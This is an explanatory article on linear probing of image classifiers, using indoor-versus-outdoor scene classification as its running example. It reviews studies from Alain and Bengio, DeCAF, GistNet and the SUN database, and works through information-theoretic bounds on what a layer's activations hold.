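# Probing vision networks for indoor versus outdoor and other scene factors, and what the probes show about stored information

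## What is a probe, and what question does it put to a network?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to find out whether that activity carries some property of the input in a readable form. The larger network stays fixed throughout. For instance, if the network sorts photographs by the object in them, a researcher may train a probe to tell from its internal activity whether a photograph shows an indoor or an outdoor scene, a distinction the network's own output doesn't include. The method takes little computation, and researchers now apply it to networks for images, speech and text, but they have not fully settled what a good score means.

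### The network as a chain of layers

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a label through a long series of simple calculations, grouped into layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a typical classifier and the one that matters most here. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and each filter writes its responses into a separate map, called a channel. Sixteen blocks of further filters follow. Each block takes the previous block's output x, computes a correction F(x), and passes on the sum F(x) + x. Over the sixteen blocks, the maps shrink from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels at the end of a block grows from 256 to 2048. Finally, the network averages each of the 2048 maps into one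 number, computes 1000 weighted sums of those numbers, and converts the sums into probabilities for 1000 possible labels.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one picture. Their number and order are the same for every picture, so one can treat them as a vector, usually written h, or as a point in a high-dimensional space. For the last block of ResNet-50, the vector has 7 × 7 × 2048 = 100,352 entries.

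Training sets the filter weights, which start out random. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on about 1.28 million photographs from the ImageNet challenge, the standard object-recognition contest of the 2010s. Each photograph has one target label, the correct answer out of 1000 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). For every batch of 256 photographs, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the target label. No other property of the photograph enters the loss. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

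### Indoor or outdoor

Photographs differ in lighting, colours, place and the position of the object, as well as in the object named by the label. A factor is any property that varies across a dataset, and it is incidental if it is not the target label, even if it correlates with the label. The running example is whether a picture shows an indoor or an outdoor scene. This factor is strongly related to the object, since sofas are mostly indoors and zebras mostly outdoors, but the training labels do not include it.

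The ImageNet challenge included a few places as categories. Russakovsky and colleagues mention beaches, and the organisers dropped "New Zealand beach" in 2011 because it was hard to localise in a picture. But many ImageNet categories mix indoor and outdoor scenes. *Places* (2016), a paper on a large database of photographs sorted by scene, gives the ice-skating rink as an example.

Researchers were classifying photographs as indoor or outdoor long before anyone probed a deep network for the distinction. In *Indoor/outdoor scene classification project*, Fitzpatrick used 1343 consumer photographs that people had labelled by hand. A linear classifier using six simple measurements of each picture, including the amount of green, the amount of blue and the change in brightness from top to bottom, got 84.7% right. Guessing "outdoor" every time would have got 52.4%, and the best published result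 he knew of, by Szummer and Picard, was 90.3%. Most photographs are therefore easy to classify, and a few are very hard. Szummer (1997), *Outdoor images missclassified as being indoor*, shows outdoor pictures that his classifier got wrong, which include flash photographs taken at dusk or at night, scenes with white walls or hazy sky, and close-ups filled by one object. A probe that scores 85% on this factor does about as well as Fitzpatrick's classifier did with six simple measurements.

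### How to fit a probe

The experimenter first freezes a trained network so that its weights can't change. She then needs pictures labeled for the factor, here "indoor" or "outdoor", which need not be the pictures the network was trained on. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the two datasets in his notation and points out that a probe's score depends on both of them, as well as on the network and the probe.

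She runs each picture through the network once and saves the activations of the chosen layer, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data and reading saved activations is faster than recomputing them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 pictures a second through ResNet-50, but could read the saved activations for 6000 a second from disk.

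The saved vectors are often far too long for a probe. Early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, yield a few million numbers per picture, and the weights of one probe on such a layer would fill several gigabytes. With that many inputs, a probe can memorise its training pictures, which makes the measurement worthless. One remedy is pooling, which replaces each channel's map with a single number. Pooling discards where in the picture the filter responded, which may matter for indoor versus outdoor, since sky tends to be at the top. The other remedy is to keep a random subset of the numbers, always the same ones. Alain and Bengio kept 1000 per layer for Inception v3 and admitted that this was not quite fair, because it keeps a quarter of the numbers in a layer of 4000 but only one in 426 in a layer of 426,320.

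Now comes the probe itself. For a layer with activations h it computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b is a list of offsets. The product Wh + b gives one score s for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two classes this comes down to a single weighted sum of the activations. The probe answers "outdoor" when the sum exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the space of activations in two. A linear probe can succeed only if indoor and outdoor pictures lie largely on opposite sides of some such surface.

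Fitting W and b is a convex problem, which is the main technical attraction of a linear probe. For a picture whose right answer is class y, the loss is

−s_y + log Σ_k exp(s_k).

The activations are fixed, so every score is linear in the unknown weights. The first term of the loss is therefore linear too, and the second, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is convex. The total loss over all the pictures is a sum of convex functions, so it is also convex, and if no small step from a point lowers the loss, it is already at its lowest value. A poor result therefore can't be blamed on an unlucky starting point, though the experimenter may have stopped training too early. A probe with its own hidden layer loses this guarantee, which is partly why Alain and Bengio rejected suggestions to use one.

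A probe must be scored on pictures it did not train on. Even then, it can do well on a test picture because the training set contains a nearly identical one. Fitzpatrick's collection held pairs and runs of nearly identical snapshots, and 82% of the pictures belonged to the same class as the one before. In his final tests, he therefore kept the two pictures before and the two after each test picture out of the training set.

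The experimenter then repeats this at each later layer, with a new W and b each time, and plots the probe's score against depth.

Some researchers attach probes while the network is still training, and they must also prevent gradients from flowing from the probe into the network. Otherwise, training would adjust the network's weights to help the probe, and the layer would come to separate indoor from outdoor because of the probe. Software libraries have a command that blocks the gradient at a chosen point. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, and in their diagrams they mark the connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction. This precaution is unnecessary when the network is finished and its activations are saved to disk.

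The method has changed little in ten years. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in hazard detection on construction sites, applies it to a model that combines an image network with a language model. The researchers probe 61 places in the model for the presence of a worker or an excavator. At each place, they average the activations over positions, put them on a common scale, fit a two-class linear probe and test it on held-out images.

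### Alain and Bengio's experiment and their question

Belinkov traces the idea of training a classifier on a network's internal vectors to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and other properties of words from the vectors that language software assigns to them. In 2016, at about the same time as several groups applied the idea to sentences, Alain and Bengio proposed it for vision. They called their classifiers "probes" and proposed putting one at every layer to see what changes with depth.

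However, they used probes almost entirely to predict the target label. On ResNet-50, they trained one probe on the input and one after each of the 16 blocks to predict the same 1000 ImageNet categories the network was trained to predict. They pooled each channel first. The table gives each probe's error rate on the validation images; random guessing would give 0.999.

| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, in order of depth |
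|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step but one. Some of the fall may come from later probes having more inputs, since pooling leaves one number per channel. That can't explain all of it, because the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, while the number of inputs stays at 1024. The deeper layers arrange information about the picture in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use, but they don't hold more of it, because no layer can add information that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio conclude that the network produces this form gradually. They found the regularity surprising, because the training loss requires such a form only at the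 very end.

The last figure in the table, a probe error of 31%, may be too high. ResNet-50's final layer is a linear softmax classifier on the averaged output of block 16, so a well-fitted probe at that point should do about as well as the network, for which He and colleagues report an error of 22.85%. They lowered their error by averaging predictions over ten crops of each picture, and Alain and Bengio used a copy of the network from a public software library, which may account for some of the gap. But the probe may also have stopped short of its best fit. Alain and Bengio say that a researcher looking for intuition need not worry much about that. They are probably right for comparisons between neighbouring layers, but a gap of eight points is large when estimating how much information a layer holds.

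They also used probes to find faults. They built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers for reading handwritten digits and added a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully and its loss looked normal, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers. On a healthier digit network, they noticed that even untrained, random layers made the digits easier for a probe to classify, which makes any probe score harder to interpret.

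In a few lines of section 3.6 of their paper, Alain and Bengio extend probes from target labels to incidental factors. They reason that layers learned for one task often serve well for another, so nothing restricts a probe to the original labels. Inserting probes throughout a model then amounts to asking, "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Alain and Bengio ran no experiment of this kind. If the factor is "indoor or outdoor", it seems that a probe could answer the question with a yes or a no.

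### Present, decodable, used

That sentence combines claims that need different evidence. A factor is present in a layer if the activations have non-zero mutual information with it. This means that someone who knew the activations could, for at least some pictures, estimate the probability of "indoor" better than someone who did not. That estimate could be easy or hard to compute.

A factor is decodable when a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out images better than a stated baseline. A claim of decodability needs to name both, because 85% accuracy for indoor versus outdoor is impressive compared with a blind guess but unremarkable compared with Fitzpatrick's colour measurements. If the probe's success is more than luck, information about the factor must be present. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. In *Probing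 Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote that when they call something absent from a part of a model, they mean only that it is not linearly encoded there.

To say that a network uses a factor is to claim that changing its internal information about the factor would change its output. A probe score can't establish this, because the experimenter computes it without looking at what the network later does with the activations. Theodoridis and colleagues generated traffic scenes that were identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear probes on the activations of several small models that answer questions about images. In some cases the probe distinguished the scenes but the model still answered the question wrongly, which they call cognitive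 failure. The information may still have affected the output in these cases, but not enough to correct the answer. Testing this requires altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

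## Can indoor and outdoor be read from a network trained only on objects?

*DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the activations of an object-recognition network could serve as features for other tasks. Donahue and colleagues wrote that good features "should cluster indoor and outdoor instances separately", even though the training labels don't mark pictures as indoor or outdoor. Their evidence on this point was a set of plots. Other researchers later trained classifiers to tell indoor from outdoor pictures. The best of them classified about 94% of pictures correctly using the activations of a network trained on ImageNet objects, but measurements taken directly from the pixels do almost as well.

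### The DeCAF plots

Donahue and colleagues used the network design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It has five convolutional layers, which slide filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Their copy had an error rate of 42.9% on the 1000 ImageNet categories, about 20 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's. They froze its weights and compared an early layer (the first to pool its filter responses) with a late one (the sixth of the eight).

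To compare the layers, they plotted the ImageNet validation pictures using t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page. They coloured each point by a broad group from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from the specific to the general. The groups formed clear clusters in the late layer but not in the early one. Two older, hand-designed descriptions of a picture, GIST and LLC, did not separate the groups either.

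They then plotted late-layer activations for SUN-397, a collection of photographs sorted into 397 kinds of scene. They again saw "very good clustering of semantic classes", with indoor versus outdoor as their example. This plot is more interesting than the first because the network had not trained on SUN-397.

### Why a held-out score is better evidence than a t-SNE plot

t-SNE works from the distances between pictures. For pictures i and j with activations h_i and h_j, it computes a weight

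p_j|i = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²),

which is large if j is among the nearest neighbours of i. The algorithm chooses the width σ_i separately for each picture so that all pictures have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then combines the weights from i to j and from j to i into a single p_ij. Next it gives every picture a position y_i on the page and computes a second set of weights, q_ij, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²). Finally it moves the positions around to reduce

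Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

This sum rises sharply if close neighbours end up far apart on the page, but hardly at all if distant pictures end up side by side. The plot therefore keeps close neighbours together but preserves almost nothing else.

A t-SNE plot can easily miss a distinction that a linear probe would find. Suppose indoor and outdoor pictures differ by a small shift along one direction in activation space, while the objects in them cause much larger differences along the other directions. A linear probe could find that direction from labelled examples. But each picture's neighbours would depend almost entirely on its object, so t-SNE would mix the indoor and outdoor points.

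A clear separation in a t-SNE plot is stronger evidence than the lack of one. t-SNE never receives the labels, so it can't fit them, as a probe with thousands of weights can. Still, someone has to judge the separation by eye, and the plot doesn't give an error rate for new pictures. t-SNE's optimization problem isn't convex, so a different random start can produce a different layout. And if sofas cluster with sofas and zebras with zebras, the indoor and outdoor colours will separate even if the layer responds only to objects.

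Donahue and colleagues trained classifiers on the SUN-397 activations to predict the scene category, not indoor versus outdoor. They fitted linear classifiers to the sixth and seventh layers, using 50 training and 50 test pictures per category, and repeated this over five random splits. Their text and table disagree about which combination of layer and classifier did best, but all four accuracies lie between 39.4% and 40.9%. Random guessing would get 0.25%, and the best earlier method, which combined many hand-designed features, got 38.0%.

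An accuracy of 41% on 397 categories is hard to convert into a score for indoor versus outdoor. One could check whether each predicted category is indoor or outdoor. The correct predictions would all be on the right side, but the other 59% could fall on either. A classifier that confuses squash courts with bowling alleys still gets indoor right, whereas one that confuses them with wheat fields does not. Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in *SUN Database*, found both mistakes, the first in a classifier that combined all their features and the second in one that used only edge directions.

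Some pairs of categories test the question more directly because the main object is the same indoors and outdoors. In Koskela and Laaksonen (2014), *Convolutional Network Features for Scene Recognition*, the best classifier combined several sets of convolutional features, including some from parts of each picture, and reached 54.7% accuracy over the 397 categories. It named the exact category for 67% of the outdoor swimming pools and 67% of the indoor ones. Detecting a pool isn't enough to tell the two categories apart, but other objects, such as deckchairs, trees and ceiling lamps, could also help.

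### A thousand labelled COCO pictures

*Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (Wu, Wu and Kreiman, 2018) directly tested whether indoor and outdoor can be read from networks trained only on objects. Both of its networks trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The first, a modified version of the standard image classifier VGG-16, learned to name an object from a tight crop around it. The second, GistNet, added a small side network that received the whole scene with the object blanked out. The side network's output joined the main network's just before the final layer, so it too was trained only on the object's name. Adding the side network raised object accuracy from 35.3% to 41.1%.

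Next, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task platform, label 1,000 COCO pictures as indoor or outdoor. They ran each whole picture through VGG-16 and GistNet's side network, then trained a logistic regression, the two-class linear probe, on the activations of a late layer. They also trained the same kind of classifier on each picture's two t-SNE coordinates.

| Input to the classifier | VGG-16 | GistNet side network |
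|---|---|---|
| Late-layer activations | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| Two t-SNE coordinates | 61% | 80% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the t-SNE plot that GistNet encodes a summary of the scene and VGG-16 doesn't. Their own probe makes that hard to accept, because the two networks' scores differ by only 2.9 points when the classifier gets the full activations. VGG-16 scores 11 points higher with the activations than with the plot, so the plot had evidently lost much of what a linear classifier could use.

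GistNet, by contrast, scores higher with the two t-SNE coordinates than with the full activations, which is surprising because the coordinates are computed from those activations. Several ordinary effects could explain this. A classifier with only two inputs has little room to overfit, and t-SNE can turn a curved boundary into a nearly straight one. t-SNE also arranges all the pictures together, so any test pictures among them affect the coordinates used to train the classifier.

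The 72.2% score is also hard to judge, because Wu and colleagues report neither the proportion of indoor pictures nor the number they tested on. The probe beat always guessing the more common label by 22 points if half of the 1,000 pictures were indoor, but by only two if 70% were. They also don't describe how they divided the pictures into training and test sets. VGG-16's late layer has 1,024 units, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 pictures perfectly, so the score suggests that they tested on held-out pictures or limited the fit in some way.

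The sampling error can be worked out for the most favourable case, in which they scored all 1,000 pictures. A proportion p measured on n pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 1.42 points for VGG-16 and 1.37 for GistNet. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be

√(1.42² + 1.37²) ≈ 1.97 points,

and the gap of 2.9 points would be about 1.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. With 200 test pictures, the gap would shrink to 0.7 standard errors. The formula is realistic for this kind of data. When Fitzpatrick repeatedly tested his indoor–outdoor classifiers on random sets of 100 photographs, the scores varied with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the formula gives 3.4.

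But the samples weren't independent, because both networks received the same pictures. The standard error of the difference therefore depends on how often exactly one of the two probes was right. If that happened on D of the 1,000 pictures, the standard error is close to √D / 1000. With D = 100 it would be one percentage point, and the gap would be convincing. If D exceeds about 210, the gap is less than two standard errors. Wu and colleagues don't report D, so their comparison doesn't settle whether the side network made indoor and outdoor any easier to read.

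The comparison also put VGG-16 at a disadvantage, because it had trained on close crops and was then given whole scenes, while the side network had trained on scenes with one piece missing. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence about networks trained on whole photographs, such as ImageNet classifiers.

### A network and hand-made features on the same pictures

Xiao and colleagues provide the strongest direct evidence, in a short passage of their paper on the SUN collection. They sorted its 397 scene categories into indoor and outdoor, leaving out two that could be either, the promenade deck and the ticket booth. They then fitted a classifier to activations from OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using up to 50 training pictures per category. They did the same with a dozen kinds of hand-designed measurement. The table gives some of the results, along with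 the scores for naming the exact scene category.

| What the classifier received | Indoor or outdoor | Which of 397 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OverFeat activations | 94.1% | 40.3% |
| All hand-designed features combined | 93.5% | 37.5% |
| Edge directions (HOG) | 89.9% | 26.3% |
| Rough map of ground, sky and upright surfaces | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| GIST | 86.9% | 16.3% |
| Thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels | 82.7% | 1.6% |
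| Colours, grouped by type of surface | 70.0% | 4.2% |

So a network trained only on objects holds the indoor-outdoor distinction in a form that a fairly simple classifier can use. This is more impressive because SUN pictures look unlike ImageNet ones. They contain 16.8 labelled objects on average, compared with 1.6 in the ImageNet contest, and the average object's bounding box fills 9% of the picture instead of 36%.

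However, simpler features also separate indoor from outdoor well. A thumbnail is nearly useless for naming the scene, yet it is enough to tell indoor from outdoor in more than four pictures out of five. The OverFeat activations make about two thirds fewer errors than the thumbnail, but they beat the combined hand-designed features by only 0.6 points. OverFeat's 94.1% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that object training taught the network this distinction. Edges, textures and layout are already enough to make most of the distinction, and some of the accuracy might remain even if the network's weights were random.

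GIST records the strength of edges at several scales and orientations in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. Donahue and colleagues found that it failed to separate semantic groups when plotted, but Xiao and colleagues got 86.9% from it with a trained classifier. They used different pictures and groups, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the early layer in the DeCAF plots, which also looked poorly clustered, might have done well with a probe. Donahue and colleagues trained no classifiers on layers before the fifth because they thought those layers were unlikely to hold richer semantic information.

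Xiao and colleagues didn't use a linear probe. Their classifier, a support vector machine with a χ² kernel, gives a picture with activations h the score

Σ a_i k(h_i, h) + b,

where the h_i belong to training pictures, the a_i and b are fitted numbers, and k measures how similar two pictures are. Its boundary can curve through the space of activations. A linear probe would probably have lost little, because on the 397 categories the linear classifiers in DeCAF did about as well (40.9%) as this one did (40.3%). But nobody has shown that for indoor versus outdoor.

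The labels are also imperfect, because each picture inherits "indoor" or "outdoor" from its category, regardless of what it shows. Xiao and colleagues noticed that many of the remaining errors were pictures with a large window or an open door, where both answers are defensible. They suspect the true accuracy is higher than 94% and call the task "nearly solved".

### Why the older scores can't be ranked against these

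Szummer and Picard (1998) reached 90.3% accuracy using only colour and texture, on the consumer photographs that Fitzpatrick also used. They cut each picture into 16 blocks and described each block by a histogram of its colours and by numbers measuring how strongly a pixel's brightness depends on its neighbours'. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, labelled each block separately. A second step combined the 16 labels, for instance by majority vote. Szummer reports that the version with colour and texture classified 634 of 694 outdoor pictures correctly.

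Fitzpatrick's report helps explain why this works so well. People had also marked whether each picture contained greenery or visible sky, and he estimated that those two labels alone would distinguish indoor from outdoor with about 86% accuracy. He also tried several sets of simple measurements, and almost all of them did about equally well.

OverFeat scored 94%, Szummer and Picard 90%, Fitzpatrick's six measurements 85% and VGG-16 72%. These scores come from different photographs, and changing the photographs can easily move a score by as much as the differences between them. VGG-16's lower score therefore doesn't show that its activations are worse for telling indoor from outdoor than Fitzpatrick's measure of greenness and a few similar numbers.

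In *Large-scale Indoor/Outdoor Image Classification via Expert Decision Fusion (EDF)*, Chen, Ren and Kuo rebuilt six older classifiers and ran them on 108,754 SUN pictures, 56.5% of them outdoor. Several had scored around 90% on sets of roughly a thousand pictures. On SUN, the rebuilt version of Szummer and Picard's method scored 82.8%, and the best of the six scored 85.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to the greater diversity of the pictures and to overfitting.

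Part of the fall may come from how Chen and colleagues rebuilt the method. They had no access to the original code, and their version starts from 1,536 numbers per picture. This equals 16 blocks times the 96 bins of the colour histogram that Fitzpatrick lists, which suggests that they left out the texture measurements. Such details affect accuracy even on the same pictures. Xiao and colleagues got 82.7% from thumbnails of SUN pictures, while Chen and colleagues got 78.7% with smaller thumbnails and another classifier.

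Image sets also differ in cues that have little to do with the scene. Chen and colleagues built one classifier from nine numbers that measure only the graininess of a picture, because they expected weak indoor light to make photographs noisier. It scored 64.5%, eight points above always answering "outdoor". A collection from one good camera might not contain this cue.

Finding out whether VGG-16 did badly in the experiment by Wu and colleagues would require computing the simple measurements on the same 1,000 COCO pictures, with the same split. Measuring the effect of object training requires networks that have the same architecture and are tested on the same pictures, but differ in their training pictures and labels. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) describes two such networks, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs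 in 205 scene categories from the Places database. The scene-trained features tended to do better on scene-recognition tasks.

The two networks responded most strongly to similar pictures in their early layers and to different ones in later layers. When the researchers pooled about 100,000 object-centred pictures from ImageNet with 108,000 scene-centred ones, ImageNet pictures made up 78% of the top 100 for the last hidden layer of the object-trained network, but 24% for the scene-trained one. *Places* adds that the last pooling layer of the object-trained network has more units that respond to parts of objects, such as the heads of dogs and people, while the scene-trained network has more that respond to beds, chairs and buildings. Object training seems to favour some scene information less than scene training does, though neither paper's comparison isolates indoor versus outdoor.

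### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies are between eight and thirteen years old, and researchers now mostly use general-purpose image encoders. Among these, CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with their captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures without labels. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no indoor–outdoor probe trained on any of these four, but the search was not exhaustive and one may exist.

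Linear probing is now a routine test for such encoders, but the probe usually predicts object categories. *DINOv3* (2025) trains a linear layer on the encoder's final summary vector to predict the ImageNet categories, then checks the result on two alternative sets of ImageNet pictures or labels. Alain and Bengio did something similar at the last layer of ResNet-50.

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), a study of what models can infer from personal videos, used CLIP to sort videos into indoor and outdoor by matching them to phrases such as "inside a room" and "street or park". With one phrase for each side, this is a linear classifier, because CLIP compares a picture's vector h with the phrase vectors t_in and t_out, and the difference between the two scores is h · (t_in − t_out). Its weights come from CLIP's text network, not from fitting to labelled pictures. CLIP is also a poor stand-in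 for a network trained only on objects, since many of its training captions mention a kitchen, a garden or the beach.

Work on related factors comes closer to a modern indoor/outdoor probe. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) probes frozen vision models for the camera's viewing direction and tests the probes on viewpoints outside their training range. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trains one linear probe per concept on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and three generations of DINO, then tests the probes on combinations of concepts held out of training. An indoor/outdoor version might train on dogs in gardens and cats in kitchens, then test on dogs in kitchens.

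## What does it mean for information to be present in a layer?

A factor is present in a layer if it has mutual information with the activations. Mutual information is hard to measure directly, but a probe's accuracy on held-out pictures gives a lower bound for it. Presence is a weak property because it doesn't determine how well a linear classifier can recover the factor. Some networks keep every detail of the picture in almost every layer, yet a linear classifier does much better at some of those layers than at others.

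### Entropy and mutual information

Let S be the factor, with the values "indoor" and "outdoor", and let Z be the activations of one layer. If a fraction p of the pictures are indoor, the entropy of S is

H(S) = h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about S before learning anything about the picture. If half the pictures are indoor, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a factor with two values. If 90% are indoor, it falls to 0.47 bit, because "indoor" is usually the right guess.

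Someone who knows the activations z can revise the probability of "indoor" to P(indoor | z). The uncertainty that remains for this picture is h(P(indoor | z)), and its average over all pictures is the conditional entropy H(S|Z). The mutual information is the difference:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The mutual information between a layer's activations and the scene label S is zero if the activations never change the probability of indoor versus outdoor, and it equals H(S), the entropy of the label, if they always determine the label. If the two classes are balanced and the activations determine the label for half the pictures but leave both labels equally likely for the other half, the mutual information is 0.5 bit.

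For a real layer, nobody knows P(indoor | z). One can't estimate it by counting how often each activation vector comes from an indoor scene, because the vectors are so long that hardly any occurs twice.

### From a probe's accuracy to bits

A probe gets around this problem. Suppose it guesses wrong on a fraction e of pictures, and call its guess Ŝ. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who knows the guess and learns whether it was wrong also knows S. The uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong is at most h(e). Therefore H(S|Ŝ) ≤ h(e), and

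I(S;Ŝ) ≥ H(S) − h(e).

This is the two-valued case of Fano's inequality. Textbooks often give a simpler version, but Scarlett and Cevher (2019) point out in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that it yields a negative number for two classes, so it is useless here.

The probe computes its guess from the activations alone, so the guess can't hold more information about S than the activations do. With balanced classes, H(S) is 1 bit, and the result is

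I(S;Z) ≥ 1 − h(e).

A probe with 90% accuracy has an error rate of e = 0.1 and a binary entropy of h(e) = 0.47, so the layer holds at least 0.53 bit about the factor. The VGG-16 probe of Wu and colleagues had 72.2% accuracy, which gives h(0.278) = 0.85 and at least 0.15 bit. This lower bound is far from proportional to accuracy, rising from 0.03 bit at 60% accuracy to 0.92 bit at 99%.

The figure of 0.15 bit is correct only if the classes are balanced, and Wu and colleagues don't report whether they are. If 70% of their pictures were indoor, H(S) would be 0.88 bit and the bound would be 0.03 bit. If 72.2% were indoor, the bound would be zero, because always answering "indoor" would do as well as the probe. The error rate must also come from held-out pictures, or the formula could give a full bit for a layer of pure noise.

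Sampling error also makes this estimate uncertain. Even if Wu and colleagues tested on all 1,000 pictures, an interval of two standard errors around 72.2% runs from about 69% to 75%, or 0.11 to 0.19 bit. Under these favourable assumptions, the network's late layer holds some information about indoor versus outdoor, though perhaps not much.

Accuracy ignores how confident the probe was. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a bound that uses the probe's probabilities instead. If the probe gives the right answer s a probability q(s|z), its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(s|z), which is the loss that probe training minimises, expressed in bits. They split it into two parts:

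cross-entropy = H(S|Z) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones on average. D is never negative, so

I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy.

Consider three probes, each 90% accurate on balanced classes. The first assigns a probability of 90% to every prediction. Its cross-entropy is 0.47 bit, which gives a bound of 0.53 bit, the same as the bound from accuracy. The second assigns a probability of 100% to the correct class for 80% of the pictures and 50% to each class for the rest. Its cross-entropy is only 0.2 bit, so the layer must hold at least 0.8 bit. The third assigns a probability of 99.9% to every prediction. Its confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy to almost 1 bit, and the bound drops to 0.002 bit. For this probe, the bound from accuracy is much better.

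All these figures are lower bounds, so a better probe could raise any of them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, but others dispute that probing should aim for the best performance.

### The data processing inequality

Each layer of an ordinary image classifier computes its activations from those of the layer before. If X is the picture, and Z₁ and Z₂ are two successive layers, then

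I(S;Z₂) ≤ I(S;Z₁) ≤ I(S;X).

By the data processing inequality, a computation can preserve or lose information about the scene factor S, but can't add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a network that detects lions in pictures of the savannah. The picture holds at most one bit about whether there is a lion, and no later layer can hold more than the picture does.

Yet probes often do better at deeper layers, which Alain and Bengio acknowledge looks like a contradiction at first. They explain that how easily information can be used matters as well as how much there is. They illustrate this with a lion, shown both as a photograph and as a page of hexadecimal digits from the image file. The digits contain more information than the photograph, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them.

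The probe's cross-entropy is the sum of H(S|Z) and D. Because H(S|Z) can't fall as one goes deeper, if the best linear probe's cross-entropy falls, D must have fallen by at least as much. The whole improvement comes from the probe's probabilities getting closer to the true ones, not from extra information in the layer.

Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 results don't fit this argument perfectly, because their probes received only one average per channel. Block 8's averages come from block 7's complete maps, not from block 7's averages. For instance, a filter in block 8 might respond to blue above grey, and its average would then carry information about layout that block 7's averages had lost. The probes' inputs may therefore have gained some information with depth, even though the complete layers could not.

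When a shortcut connection skips several layers, the layer where it rejoins the network can contain more information than the layers it skipped. This is why the second half of Alain and Bengio's 128-layer digit network could work even though the first half was useless. The inequality still holds between the outputs of successive ResNet blocks, because each block's output, F(x) + x, depends only on its input x.

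### A network that loses nothing

An ordinary network may lose information at any layer, and it's hard to tell how much. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) designed *i-RevNet*, a classifier that can't lose any information until its final step, to test the common belief that networks succeed by discarding irrelevant detail.

Each block of their network receives the activations in two halves, a and b, and computes two new halves:

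a′ = R(b)
b′ = a + F(b).

F is a small stack of filters like those in a ResNet block, and R at most rearranges the numbers in b. We can undo the block by reversing the rearrangement to get b from a′, then computing F(b) again and subtracting it from b′ to get a. This works even if F can't be undone, because a′ still contains every number in b.

Most classifiers also lose information when they shrink their maps, for example by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values. Jacobsen and colleagues instead move the four values into four separate channels. In one version of their network, every layer before the final step therefore has 150,528 numbers, as many as the input picture. The final step averages over positions and computes scores for the 1000 categories.

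This version had an error rate of 26.7% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet with about as many weights. A larger version, which also loses no information before the final step, matched the ResNet but needed 181 million weights instead of 26 million. When the researchers ran the smaller network backwards from its last layer, the reconstructed pictures differed from the originals by about three parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

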